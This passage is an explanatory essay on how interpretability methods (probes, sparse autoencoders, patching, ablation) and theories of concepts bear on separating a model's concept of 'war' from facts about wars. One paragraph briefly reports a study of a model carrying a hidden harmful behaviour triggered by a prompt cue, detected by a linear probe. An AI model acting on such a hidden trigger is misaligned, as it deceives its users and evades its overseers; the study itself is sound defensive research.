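# Separating a concept from facts about it in language models: the case of "war"

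## What it means to probe a language model for a concept

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and a user can ask them both "Is a border skirmish a war?" and "When did the Crimean War end?" The first question requires concept knowledge, which is whatever a person or a model needs to sort cases and draw inferences about a kind of thing. The second requires fact knowledge, which is knowledge of a particular case (the war ended in 1856). A good model answers both, but its answers alone don't show whether they draw on separable things inside the model or on a single body of remembered examples.

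The question matters in practice for interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers often train a small classifier, or probe, on a model's internal numbers and present it as a detector of some concept. A probe presented as a detector of war may respond only to the two World Wars and a few dozen other familiar wars, and it could then miss a war between two invented states. No published study appears to have run the full test on war, so the evidence comes from other concepts and war can only be a worked example.

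Philosophers and engineers disagree about what a concept is. As a starting point, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that recurs across instances and contexts. Bau Lab's course notes, *Are Concepts Different from Words?*, emphasize what stays constant when the wording or the language changes.

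### Tokens, layers, weights and activations

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" after "mud" and "fish" comes to stand for a riverbank. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's list separately, and it often has a role in retrieving facts. Both parts add their results to the list they received:

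new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for a given token at a given layer. Weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the activations it receives. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt, while the model computes new activations for each text. Before a prompt mentions the Crimean War, the year the war ended can be stored only in the weights. Once a prompt asks for that year, the activations must contain information from which the model can produce "1856". Most probes read activations, so they examine what the model has computed for one text, and only indirectly what its weights store.

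An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space. Researchers measure how far an activation *h* lies along a direction *w* by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products, which is written *w·h*. They interpret the result as how strongly the model represents something. This interpretation depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that, for entities and for properties that do not come in degrees, the size of the number reflects how salient the thing is in the text, so a high value on a war direction doesn't necessarily mean that the war is big.

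### Probes and sparse autoencoder features

To build a probe for war, a researcher might collect 1,000 sentences, half about wars and half about riots, strikes and football matches. She labels each sentence, runs it through the model and saves the activation *h* at one layer. A linear probe computes *w·h + b* and classifies the sentence as "war" if the result is above zero. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels on 800 of the sentences, and she measures the probe's accuracy on the other 200. The model's weights do not change. The trained *w* is a candidate for the model's "war direction".

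A probe's score means little without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a score of 87.8, which cannot be judged high or low on its own. One baseline is a classifier that always guesses the more common label. Another is the same probe trained on a model with random weights, since even random activations preserve much information about the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) added a control task with randomly assigned labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones has a selectivity of 35 points, while a more flexible probe that scores 97% and 90% has a selectivity of only 7. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes tended to be more selective, which is one reason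 to prefer them.

A probe can find only what someone has labeled, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct each of the language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Training penalizes it for inaccurate reconstructions and for using too many directions at once. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

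Templeton and colleagues (2024) used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for a particular instance, the Golden Gate Bridge. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, it became active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. Templeton and colleagues also found a feature for a kind of thing, transit infrastructure, which responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. A known fault of sparse autoencoders, called absorption, makes it risky to conclude from these features that the model keeps kinds and instances apart. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its direction. A "war" feature could stay at zero on a sentence about the Crimean War simply because a "Crimean War" feature already covers the case.

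### Patching, steering and ablation

Probes and features come from observation. To find out what the numbers do, researchers change them and watch the output.

A researcher can ablate a component by replacing its output with zeros or with its average value. She can also ablate a single direction *w* by removing the part of an activation *h* that lies along it, which leaves *h* − (*w·h* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. To steer the model, she adds a direction *v*, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation, which gives *h* + α*v*. A common choice for *v* is the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on a contrasting set. When researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

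Patching copies activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Boer War ended in" with 1902. A researcher runs the same model on "The Crimean War ended in", saves the activation at the name of the war, and inserts it at the matching place when the model processes the Boer War sentence. If the answer changes to 1856, the copied activation carried information that determines the date.

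### Decodable, used and stored apart

These methods support three different claims, which are easy to confuse. The first is that a classifier can decode some information from the activations. The second, stronger claim is that the model uses that information to produce its answers. The third is that the model stores the information separately from other information, so that it could lose one and keep the other.

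A toy model shows how decodability can hold without the other conditions. It only outputs the year an event ended, and its weights amount to a table with one row per event.

| Event | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Crimean War | 1856 | +1 |
| Boer War | 1902 | +1 |
| Great Exhibition | 1851 | −1 |
| Chicago World's Fair | 1893 | −1 |

Given the name of an event, the toy copies that event's row into its activation and prints the first number, which is the date. A probe trained on these activations can use the second number to separate wars from exhibitions with 100% accuracy, but the toy doesn't use that number. If it is set to zero, so that (1856, +1) becomes (1856, 0), the toy still prints the same dates. The toy also doesn't store the war label separately from the date, since both are in one row and deleting the row deletes both.

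We can also make the toy print "war" whenever the second number is positive. It then uses the label, but its storage doesn't change. It sorts its four events perfectly but can't sort a fifth, such as an invented war, because it has no row to copy for that event.

Real models contain unused information too. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. Elazar and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained linear probes for properties such as parts of speech and removed the directions they found. Removing a property that probes predicted accurately did not necessarily hurt the model's performance much. By contrast, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust activations,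 and the model improved on sentences designed to test agreement. Belinkov reports these results as conflicting, and they suggest that probes find information the model uses only some of the time. Even when an ablation has no effect, the model may still use the information, because it may hold the same information in a second place.

Decoding is enough for some purposes, such as safety monitoring, which needs a reliable signal whether or not the model uses it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied a model with a hidden harmful behaviour activated by a trigger in the prompt. A simple linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Saying that a model has a concept of war is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model uses the information the probe detects.

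The claim about storage is the hardest to establish. Finding separate directions in the activations does not establish it, because in the toy example the year and the war label are at right angles and still come from the same row of weights. Complete independence may also be too much to expect. Beckmann and Queloz identify concepts with features and facts with learned connections between features, such as the one that links Michael Jordan to basketball. On that account, a model that lost its "war" feature might keep the link from "Crimean War" to "1856" but lose the link from "Crimean War" to "war". A useful test therefore has to measure how much of each kind of knowledge survives.

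### Why a double dissociation is stronger evidence

Such a test already exists in the study of brain injury, where clinicians observe which abilities a patient has lost and which remain. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) reports that people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can still play chess, do arithmetic and draw on their knowledge of the world. When damage harms one ability and spares another, the pattern is called a single dissociation. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to models, with ablation in place of injury.

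When an ablation harms one task much more than another, a single dissociation, it is difficult to rule out that the first task is just easier to disrupt. Suppose an ablation cuts a model's accuracy on the dates of wars from 80% to 20%, but its accuracy at telling wars from other conflicts only from 95% to 90%. The ablated part may hold dates. But almost any damage might lower accuracy on dates first, because a year has to be exactly right, whereas a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

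Suppose a different ablation cuts accuracy at sorting conflicts from 95% to 60% but leaves accuracy on dates at 78%. This can't be explained by dates being easier to disrupt, because damage severe enough to impair the sorting this much should then have impaired the dates as well. Together, the two results form a double dissociation. The simplest explanation is that the two abilities depend at least partly on different components, though they may still share many others, such as the early layers that process the wording of the question. The researcher also has to choose the components using one set of questions and measure the damage on another, or she may only be selecting components that showed this pattern by chance.

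Barez and colleagues' measure of specificity suits this design. It divides the effect on the target ability by the summed effects on all the abilities tested. The ablation that harmed dates scores 60/65, or 0.92, and the one that harmed sorting scores 35/37, or 0.95. The reliability of these scores depends on the scales used to measure each ability. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares damage to comprehension with damage to production, and controls for severity by measuring how far each ablation shifts the model's next-token probabilities. The paper still withdrew two of its measures, one because its scale was arbitrary and the other because a term common to both scores explained the result.

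Double dissociations do occur in large models. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave six models 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most, then replaced those neurons' activations while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were not. As a double dissociation requires, each domain's neurons mattered mainly for that domain. Replacing the activations of language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere. Doing the same with physical reasoning neurons lowered it by 16.0% on other physical reasoning tasks and by 4.1% elsewhere.

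None of those domains contrasts a concept with facts about its instances. An earlier study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), comes closer. According to Han and colleagues, it grouped word meanings with grammar, and knowledge retrieval with reasoning, and found some separation between the two groups. Telling a war from a riot depends largely on word meaning, while producing "1856" is retrieval, so the result gives some support to separate mechanisms for concepts and facts. But each group mixes several abilities, and most of the separation might come from the difference between grammar and reasoning rather than the difference between concepts and facts.

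## Where the concept of war ends and facts about wars begin

Some questions about war clearly require knowledge of the concept and others knowledge of facts, but "Do wars cause refugees?" is harder to place because its answer is neither part of the definition of war nor about a particular war. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about where to draw the line between meaning and fact, and some deny that there is one.

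### Three kinds of statement

Most statements about war are definitions, generic claims (which are about wars in general but allow exceptions), or statements about a particular war.

| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| A war has at least two sides. | Definitional |
| A war involves organised violence. | Definitional |
| Every war is a conflict. | Definitional |
| Wars cause refugees. | Generic |
| Wars are expensive. | Generic |
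| Soldiers fight in wars. | Generic |
| Democracies rarely fight wars against each other. | Generic |
| The Korean War began in 1950. | Particular |
| The Crimean War ended in 1856. | Particular |
| Britain and Argentina fought a war over the Falkland Islands. | Particular |

One way to sort statements about war is to ask how a listener would react to a supposed exception. If someone reports a war with only one side, the listener will suspect that the speaker has misused the word. The listener can easily accept a war that drove nobody from home, and "Wars cause refugees" remains true, just as "Dogs have four legs" remains true despite three-legged dogs. A particular statement has no exceptions because it is about a single case, and people have to consult the record to find out whether it is true.

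The table has two boundaries. The analytic-synthetic boundary separates definitional statements, which seem true because of what the words mean, from statements that also depend on how the world is. The general-particular boundary separates statements about single wars from all the others. Generic claims lie between the two, so they are part of the concept if it ends at the general-particular boundary, but not if it ends at the analytic-synthetic one. The philosopher Quine attacked the analytic-synthetic boundary in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). The main challenge to the general-particular boundary comes from a psychological theory that a concept consists of remembered instances.

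### Hard cases

Civil wars show that "a war is a conflict between states" is at best a generalisation, even though it looks like a definition. It fits the Crimean War and the Falklands War, but not the American Civil War. "A war is a conflict between organised sides" fits all three.

The Cold War had two organised sides, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other in open battle. One response is to treat "cold war" as a single expression with its own meaning, so a person can't tell whether something is a war from its name alone. Quine considers treating "bachelor of arts" the same way, which would otherwise be a counterexample to the claim that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are interchangeable.

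Whether the "war on drugs" is literally a war depends on which events the speaker has in mind. The phrase seems to be a metaphor when it refers to a campaign of arrests and school talks, since drugs are not a side and cannot fight back. But years of gun battles between an army and drug cartels might be a war in the ordinary sense.

Turkey declared war on Germany in February 1945, but its troops never fought. In law the two countries were at war, so the legal sense of the word conflicts with "A war involves organised violence". The reverse happened in the Korean War, which the United States fought without declaring war. Declarations and fighting usually go together, so speakers have little reason to decide which matters more until they meet a case with only one of them.

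Political scientists sometimes settle such questions with a number. The Correlates of War project, which compiles data on past conflicts, uses a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Quine, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, calls this kind of definition an "explication". It keeps the clear uses of a word and makes the unclear ones more precise. Quine adds that two explications can agree on every clear use and differ elsewhere. Thresholds of 500 and 1,000 deaths would both include the First World War, but only the lower one would include a conflict that killed 700 people. The Falklands War is estimated to have killed around 900, so a strict threshold of 1,000 would exclude something nearly everyone calls a war. "A war causes at least 1,000 battle deaths" can therefore be true by definition in a data set even though it is false in ordinary English.

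### The case for a line

The argument for an analytic-synthetic boundary starts from how speakers react to sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) contrasts "All ophthalmologists are doctors" with "Some ophthalmologists are rich". Anyone who knows the words accepts that ophthalmologists are doctors, but has to find out whether any of them are rich.

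The next premise is that this difference comes from meaning and not just from habit. Someone raised on poems about the trenches may always think of mud when she thinks of war, yet she can make sense of "a war without mud" but not of "a war with one side". Immanuel Kant explained the difference by saying that some predicates are contained in the concept of the subject. For him, the concept of a body contains being extended in space but not being heavy. Critics objected that "contained" is a metaphor and may describe only what people happen to think of.

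The logician Gottlob Frege offered a more exact test. A sentence is analytic if replacing its words with definitions or synonyms turns it into a truth of logic. If "ophthalmologist" means "doctor who specializes in eyes", then "All ophthalmologists are doctors" becomes "All doctors who specialize in eyes are doctors", which is true whatever "doctor" and "eyes" mean. Suppose "war" means "violent conflict between two or more organised sides". Substituting this definition turns "A war has at least two sides" into a truth of logic, but not "Wars cause refugees". On this view, someone who knows only what "war" means can know the definitional statements but needs more information to know the rest.

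Linguists draw a similar line between a dictionary, which records what words mean, and an encyclopedia, which records what the world is like. Katz and Fodor (1963), in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*, gave the classic argument for keeping the encyclopedia out of a theory of meaning. It has five steps:

1. Speakers understand sentences they have never met before. They have heard only finitely many, so they must know the meanings of words and rules for combining them.
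2. Some of this understanding needs no context. Suppose that an anonymous letter contains a single sentence. English speakers will notice that "The bill is large" has two meanings and that "The paint is silent" is odd. Someone equipped only with a grammar of English would notice neither.
3. Choosing the right meaning in a context can require almost any fact about the world. A shop that sells "alligator shoes" sells shoes made from alligators, and a shop that sells "horse shoes" sells shoes for horses. Readers know this because horses wear shoes and alligators don't.
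4. Nobody can systematise everything that speakers know about the world.
5. A theory of meaning should therefore explain only the understanding that needs no context, and its dictionary should leave out the rest.

Katz and Fodor also described what a dictionary entry should contain. Their entry for "bachelor" has four senses, including a young knight and a young fur seal without a mate. Each sense consists of general markers, such as (Human) and (Male), followed by a "distinguisher" for what is specific to that sense, such as [who has never married]. An entry for "war" in the same style might read (Event), (Conflict), [between organised sides using violence], and would not include the Crimean War or refugees.

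The argument is convincing as advice to linguists but weaker as a claim about minds. Speakers might not store word meanings separately, even though nobody can write a complete theory of world knowledge. Wierzbicka (1995), in *Dictionaries vs. encyclopaedias*, tried to fill this gap by arguing that the study of language reveals a non-arbitrary line between linguistic and other knowledge, and that this supports the view that the mind has both a dictionary and an encyclopedia. Lehmann (2026), in *Dictionary vs. encyclopedia*, gives the example of a person who knows only that a heron is a large bird. That person can use the word "heron" without attracting attention, except among ornithologists.

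### The case against it

Quine accepted that "No unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic. His doubts were about "No bachelor is married", which can be turned into a truth of logic only if "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. He looked for an explanation of synonymy that didn't already rely on the idea of an analytic sentence.

Dictionary definitions don't explain synonymy, because a lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that people already use the two expressions synonymously. Synonymy also requires more than being able to swap two expressions without turning a true sentence into a false one. In a language that only describes how things are, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" could pass that test despite differing in meaning, because they may apply to exactly the same animals. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language would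 exclude such pairs, since it is necessary that creatures with hearts have hearts, but not that they have kidneys. But "necessarily", in the sense required, applies only to analytic sentences, so the explanation presupposes the analyticity it was supposed to explain. Quine also considered artificial languages with explicit rules of meaning, but objected that such rules can list a language's analytic sentences without explaining what makes them analytic.

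Quine then proposed instead that evidence tests beliefs together, not one at a time, so a person who meets contrary evidence can choose which belief to give up. For example, a lawyer who thinks that every war begins with a declaration might read about Korea. She could decide that some wars are undeclared, or keep her rule and call Korea a "police action". If she gives up the rule, Quine sees no sharp distinction between learning something about wars and changing what she means by "war". In his view, people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs, and any statement can be revised.

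Quine thought that people would give up "There are brick houses on Elm Street" after a single visit to the street, but would revise the laws of logic much more reluctantly. He held that this difference is "only one of degree". On this view, a statement of the Korean War's date is almost as easy to give up as the one about brick houses, while "A war has at least two sides" is harder to give up, more like the laws of logic.

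Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied to Quine in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that a distinction can be real even if nobody can define it without using related terms. Speakers largely agree on which new sentences to call analytic, which would be strange if the term marked no real distinction. People also don't believe a neighbour who says that her three-year-old understands advanced logic, but if she says that her three-year-old is an adult, they don't understand what she means. Quine later proposed in *The Roots of Reference* (1973) that a sentence is analytic if everybody learns that it is true by learning its words. Bealer wrote in *Analyticity* (1998) that a number of prominent philosophers had rejected Quine's arguments but that scepticism about the term "analytic" prevailed.

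Grice and Strawson's examples show that speakers respond to a real difference, but not that the difference is sharp, because a difference of degree would explain the same reactions. Quine's argument also doesn't challenge the distinction between general and particular claims, since he gives no reason to doubt that "The Korean War began in 1950" is about one war and "Wars cause refugees" is about wars in general.

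The linguist John Haiman made a similar argument against the dictionary in *Dictionaries and Encyclopedias* (1980). He considered several ways of separating dictionaries from encyclopedias, such as distinguishing essential from accidental properties or linguistic from cultural knowledge. He concluded that none of them works and that dictionaries are encyclopedias. In *Linguistic knowledge and cultural knowledge* (1979), Keesing had made the related argument that systems of meaning presuppose a culture's assumptions about the world, based partly on Kwaio, a language of the Solomon Islands.

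Later linguists developed this position into the encyclopaedic view of meaning. As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) presents it, dictionary knowledge is part of world knowledge. The word "safe" can mean unlikely to come to harm, unlikely to cause harm or secured in one place, and listeners use what they know about babies, ladders and secrets to work out which is meant. Understanding even "bachelor", philosophers' favourite example of a word with a definition, requires knowing that people wouldn't normally apply it to certain unmarried men, such as a pope.

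Defenders of the dictionary view can accept much of this. Katz and Fodor used the example of alligator shoes to show that listeners choose between meanings using world knowledge, and they concluded that this is separate from knowing the meanings. Both sides can therefore explain the example of "safe", so it doesn't settle the question. The pope is a harder case for the dictionary view, because it's unclear whether "bachelor" applies to him at all.

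The encyclopaedic view can also grade knowledge without requiring a boundary. The linguist Ronald Langacker proposed that a piece of knowledge is more central to a word's meaning if it is conventional (widely shared), generic (true of many cases), intrinsic (about the thing itself) and characteristic (true of few other things). "A war has at least two sides" is conventional, generic and intrinsic, but not characteristic, because it is also true of football matches. "Wars cause refugees" is also conventional and generic, but it is about an effect of war, and floods have the same effect. "The Crimean War ended in 1856" is the least generic, because it applies to only one war.

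### What each theory of concepts implies

Whether someone could lose every fact about particular wars and keep the concept depends on what a concept is. In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) distinguish two ways one concept can involve another. On the containment model, the simpler concept is part of the more complex one, so nobody can think of dropping an accordion without using the concept of an accordion. On the inferential model, the concepts are only linked, so a person can think of red without thinking of colour, provided she is disposed to infer that red things are coloured. Losing CONFLICT would therefore destroy WAR if WAR contained it, but WAR might survive if the two were only linked, although the person would no longer infer that a war is a conflict.

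**Definitions.** The classical theory holds that a concept consists of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. According to Margolis and Laurence, a person classifies something as a bird by breaking the concept BIRD into its parts and checking that each applies. A person learns a concept by assembling its parts. The theory implies that a concept is fully separable from its instances, so a person who forgot every actual war could still check a new conflict against the definition. But definitions are hard to find. Putnam (1970) noted in *Is Semantics Possible?* that "bachelor" has an obvious definition but that the overwhelming majority of general names do not. The hard cases above suggest that "war" also lacks one.

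**Prototypes.** The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found in the 1970s that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They judge a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. These results led to the theory that a concept is a summary of typical features, some of which matter more than others. A toy example with four remembered events, each scored 1 or 0 on four features, shows how this could work for war.

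| Remembered event | Organised sides | Violence | Political aim | Lasts for months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimean War | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Six-Day War | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Street riot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Football match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the two wars is (1, 1, 1, 0.5), and the average of the other two events is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Suppose two gangs fight for a year over the profits from a harbour. Their fight scores (1, 1, 0, 1). Adding up the differences gives a distance of 1.5 from the war average and 2 from the other average, so the gangs are fighting a war, though not a typical one.

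A person who has formed these averages can forget all four events and still classify the gangs, so the prototype theory also makes the concept separable from its instances. But it removes the analytic-synthetic boundary, because "causes refugees" could be another column in the table, no different in kind from "organised sides".

**Stored exemplars.** Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer argued in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978) that people may classify new cases by comparing them with remembered ones, without forming a summary. In their model, the similarity between two cases is a product with one factor for each feature. The factor is 1 if the feature matches and a smaller number if it doesn't. The probability of calling a new case a war is then

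total similarity to remembered wars / total similarity to all remembered cases.

Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. The gang conflict differs from the Crimean War on one feature (0.2) and from the Six-Day War on two (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). It also differs from the riot and the football match on two features each (0.04 + 0.04). The probability of "war" is therefore 0.24/0.32, or 75%. If the person forgets the Crimean War, it falls to 0.04/0.12, or 33%. If she forgets both wars, it falls to 0 for this conflict and every other, so on this theory removing every instance removes the concept.

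But the table contains no dates. A person who forgot when the Crimean War ended, in 1856, or even what it was called, could still use its row to classify the gangs. So under exemplar theory, someone can forget many facts about wars and keep the concept, as long as they retain some trace of the wars themselves.

Medin and Schaffer tested the exemplar model by asking volunteers to sort geometric figures and drawings of faces into two groups. As the model predicts, the volunteers made fewer errors on an item that closely resembled other members of its group than on one nearer to the group's average. But each group had only four or five items to learn, so the volunteers may have memorised them. People may learn a category as large and varied as war differently.

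In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity alone can't explain concepts, because any two things are alike in endlessly many ways. They proposed that people's theories of how the world works determine which similarities matter. Someone who sees a guest jump into a swimming pool fully dressed may decide that he is drunk, although no list of the features of drunkenness includes jumping into pools. A theory of war might include what the sides want, why they use violence to get it and what would make them stop. A person could apply this theory to a new conflict without remembering an old one, so the concept is separable from facts about particular wars. It isn't separable from all generic claims, because the theory partly consists of them. For example, the claim that wars cause refugees follows from the facts that fighting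 is dangerous and that people flee danger.

**Atoms.** Jerry Fodor, who had defended dictionary entries with Katz, later took the opposite view, arguing in *Concepts* (1998) that the concept expressed by a simple word usually has no parts. On this view, a concept is the concept of war because it is reliably connected to wars, and no particular belief about them is required. Atomism therefore makes the concept separable from every fact, and also from the definitional statements in the first table. This complete separation is hard to test because, for an atomist, sorting conflicts well shows that a person has useful beliefs connected to the concept, and the concept itself might survive the loss of all of them.

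Each of these theories may describe part of the concept. Laurence and Margolis propose that a concept is an atom linked to several kinds of structure. If they are right, a person might use a definition to rule out the football match as a war, a typical example to recognise the Crimean War and a theory to make sense of the gangs. Losing her memories of actual wars would then impair her ability to classify some conflicts more than others.

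### Two thought experiments

A man could memorize the dates, places and commanders of every war in history and still have to guess whether a new conflict, riot or invasion described to him is a war. He knows which events people have called wars, which is close to what philosophers call the word's extension, the set of things it applies to, but he doesn't know the word's meaning. Two expressions can have the same extension and different meanings. In Quine's example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals but don't mean the same thing.

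A defender of exemplar theory can argue that the reciter lacks the concept, despite having stored every instance, because he stored only names and dates. His memory lacks the features needed for comparison, like the toy table with its feature columns removed.

It is also unclear how much he knows. To know that the Crimean War ended in 1856, he presumably has to know what it is for a war to end. If he doesn't, he can produce the correct sentence without fully understanding it. Knowing facts about wars may therefore depend on having the concept, and a quiz about dates would not detect this.

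Suppose a woman from a remote place has never heard of an actual war, but a teacher has explained to her that groups of people sometimes organise to fight over land or power, and that this differs from a brawl or a hunt. She reads about the gangs and the harbour, asks sensible questions about who commands them and what they want, and classifies most new conflicts as other people do. The classical theory and the theory view can both easily explain how she does this. An exemplar theorist has to say that she compares the new conflicts with something, perhaps with wars she imagined while the teacher was talking. This is possible, but it weakens the theory, because the comparison no longer requires memories of real cases.

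She can also use what she knows about danger and money to infer some generic claims, such as that wars create refugees and are expensive. She can't work out that democracies rarely fight each other, because this depends on which wars have happened. Generic claims therefore include both what follows from understanding war and what people learn by examining many wars.

Both characters are coherent on at least some theories, but that doesn't show that either could exist. Evidence from patients with brain injuries is relevant to whether either could.

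### A graded definition

Quine's objections make it unwise to rest the distinction between concept knowledge and fact knowledge on analytic truth. The woman in the thought experiment suggests a better basis. She shares something with everyone who understands "war", although she hasn't heard of any of the wars that they know about. The working definition is therefore as follows:

- Knowledge about wars is **concept knowledge** to the extent that it helps someone sort new cases or draw inferences about them, and that she would still have it if she had learned about different wars.
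- It is **fact knowledge** to the extent that it concerns a particular war and that she would lack it if she had never learned about that war.

Suppose one student has studied only the wars of ancient Greece and another only those of the twentieth century. Both know that a war has at least two sides, which is concept knowledge. Only the second knows that the Korean War began in 1950, which is fact knowledge. Both probably know that wars are expensive, so this generic claim is close to the concept. They may disagree about whether democracies fight each other, because Athens attacked Syracuse when both were democracies. That claim is therefore closer to the facts. The threshold of 1,000 battle deaths is not part of the ordinary concept, because both students could classify conflicts well without it.

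The definition describes what people can do but doesn't specify how they do it. The two students may agree about a new conflict because they have the same definition or theory of war, or because each compares the conflict with the wars she remembers. In the second case, they share an ability but have no stored knowledge of war in common, and each would lose the ability if she forgot those wars.

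## Prompts that call on the concept but not on the facts

An isolating prompt is one that a model can answer with the concept of war but not from memorised facts about particular wars. For example, a prompt could describe what the armies of Norvia and Tesk did and ask whether it was a war. Norvia and Tesk are invented, so the model can't have memorised anything about them. "When did the Crimean War end?" is not isolating, because the model needs a memorised date. "Who won the war between Norvia and Tesk?" isn't isolating either, because the concept of war doesn't determine who wins one.

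A model that answers such prompts well has an ability that doesn't depend on facts about the case. It may still reach its answers by comparing the case with traces of the wars in its training data, as in exemplar theory. No prompt alone can rule that out.

| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare word | war |
| Neutral frame | The concept of war |
| Request for a definition | What is a war? |
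| Description to be named | What is the word for an armed conflict between organised sides? |
| Invented case | The armies of Norvia and Tesk shelled each other for a year. Was this a war? |
| Nonsense word | A blick has organised sides that use violence against each other. Is a football match a blick? |
| Minimal pair | The Norvian army fired at / alongside the Teskan army. Were they at war? |

### Bare words and frames

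A prompt that is a single word, such as "war", gives the model no task, so a researcher has no answer to mark right or wrong. The researcher can still compare the model's activations for "war" with those for "riot", but the activations for "war" may reflect anything associated with the word in the training text, including the World Wars, the war on drugs and the card game.

Putting "war" in a phrase narrows the possibilities but also adds content. "Tell me about war" invites examples, and therefore facts. "The concept of war" could be the title of a philosophy essay, so the activations may reflect such essays as much as war.

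An independent researcher measured the effect of frames in an informal experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. The experiment compared ten abstract terms, such as "immigration policy" and "censorship", with ten concrete ones, such as "limestone" and "volcano". At first the abstract terms appeared in sentences like "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" and the concrete ones in sentences like "One of the components of limestone is". The researcher used a sparse autoencoder to identify the features active for each group, and few were active for both. But the frames also differed between the groups, so some features might have responded to "debate" or "components" rather than to the terms themselves. A reader suggested trying the terms alone, in other frames and in sentences from ordinary text, and the researcher did all three.

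The measure of overlap was the Jaccard similarity, the number of features active on both sides divided by the number active on at least one side. It is 0 if the sides share no features and 1 if they share all of them.

| Prompts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Frames tailored to each side | 0.059 |
| Generic frames, such as "Describe limestone:" | about 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Bare words | 0.154 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 0.325 |

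The two sides differed in every condition, but the tailored frames cut the overlap to about a third or less of its value in generic frames. A comparison of "The concept of war" with "The history of the Crimean War" would have the same fault, because the words "concept" and "history" differ as well as the things they introduce. The Wikipedia figure is not strictly comparable with the others, because the researcher read the Wikipedia activations at the target word but those for the handmade prompts at the last token, which might be "limestone", "is" or a colon depending on the frame.

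For the concrete words, 57 features favoured the same side in at least four of the five frames, compared with only 18 for the abstract words. What the model computed for an abstract word therefore seemed to depend more on the frame. If this is also true of "war", a result from a single frame may not hold in others. All 75 features were active in at least one of the roughly 280 Wikipedia sentences, but the researcher hadn't checked whether they still favoured the same side there.

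The experiment used only ten words on each side and one very small model. About 30% of the robust features seemed to be accidents of the word list, such as a feature for the letter "m". The experiment included no ablations, so it is unclear whether the model uses these features. The contrast is also wrong for separating concepts from facts, because "limestone" and "immigration policy" are both general terms and neither names an instance.

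### Definitions

A good answer to "What is a war?" is weak evidence that a model has the concept, because the model can repeat a definition from a dictionary, encyclopedia or textbook. The definition is then something it has memorised, like the date of the Crimean War.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They treat a concept as a set of rules for classifying things, so "haiku" is a concept but Abraham Lincoln's year of birth is not. They argue that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so an exam can rule out every likely misunderstanding with a few well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly will also apply the concept correctly elsewhere, but a model might answer them correctly and still misapply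 the concept in ways no person would. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name.

They used definitions as the keystone and asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three further tasks:

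- **Classification:** decide whether an example is an instance of the concept.
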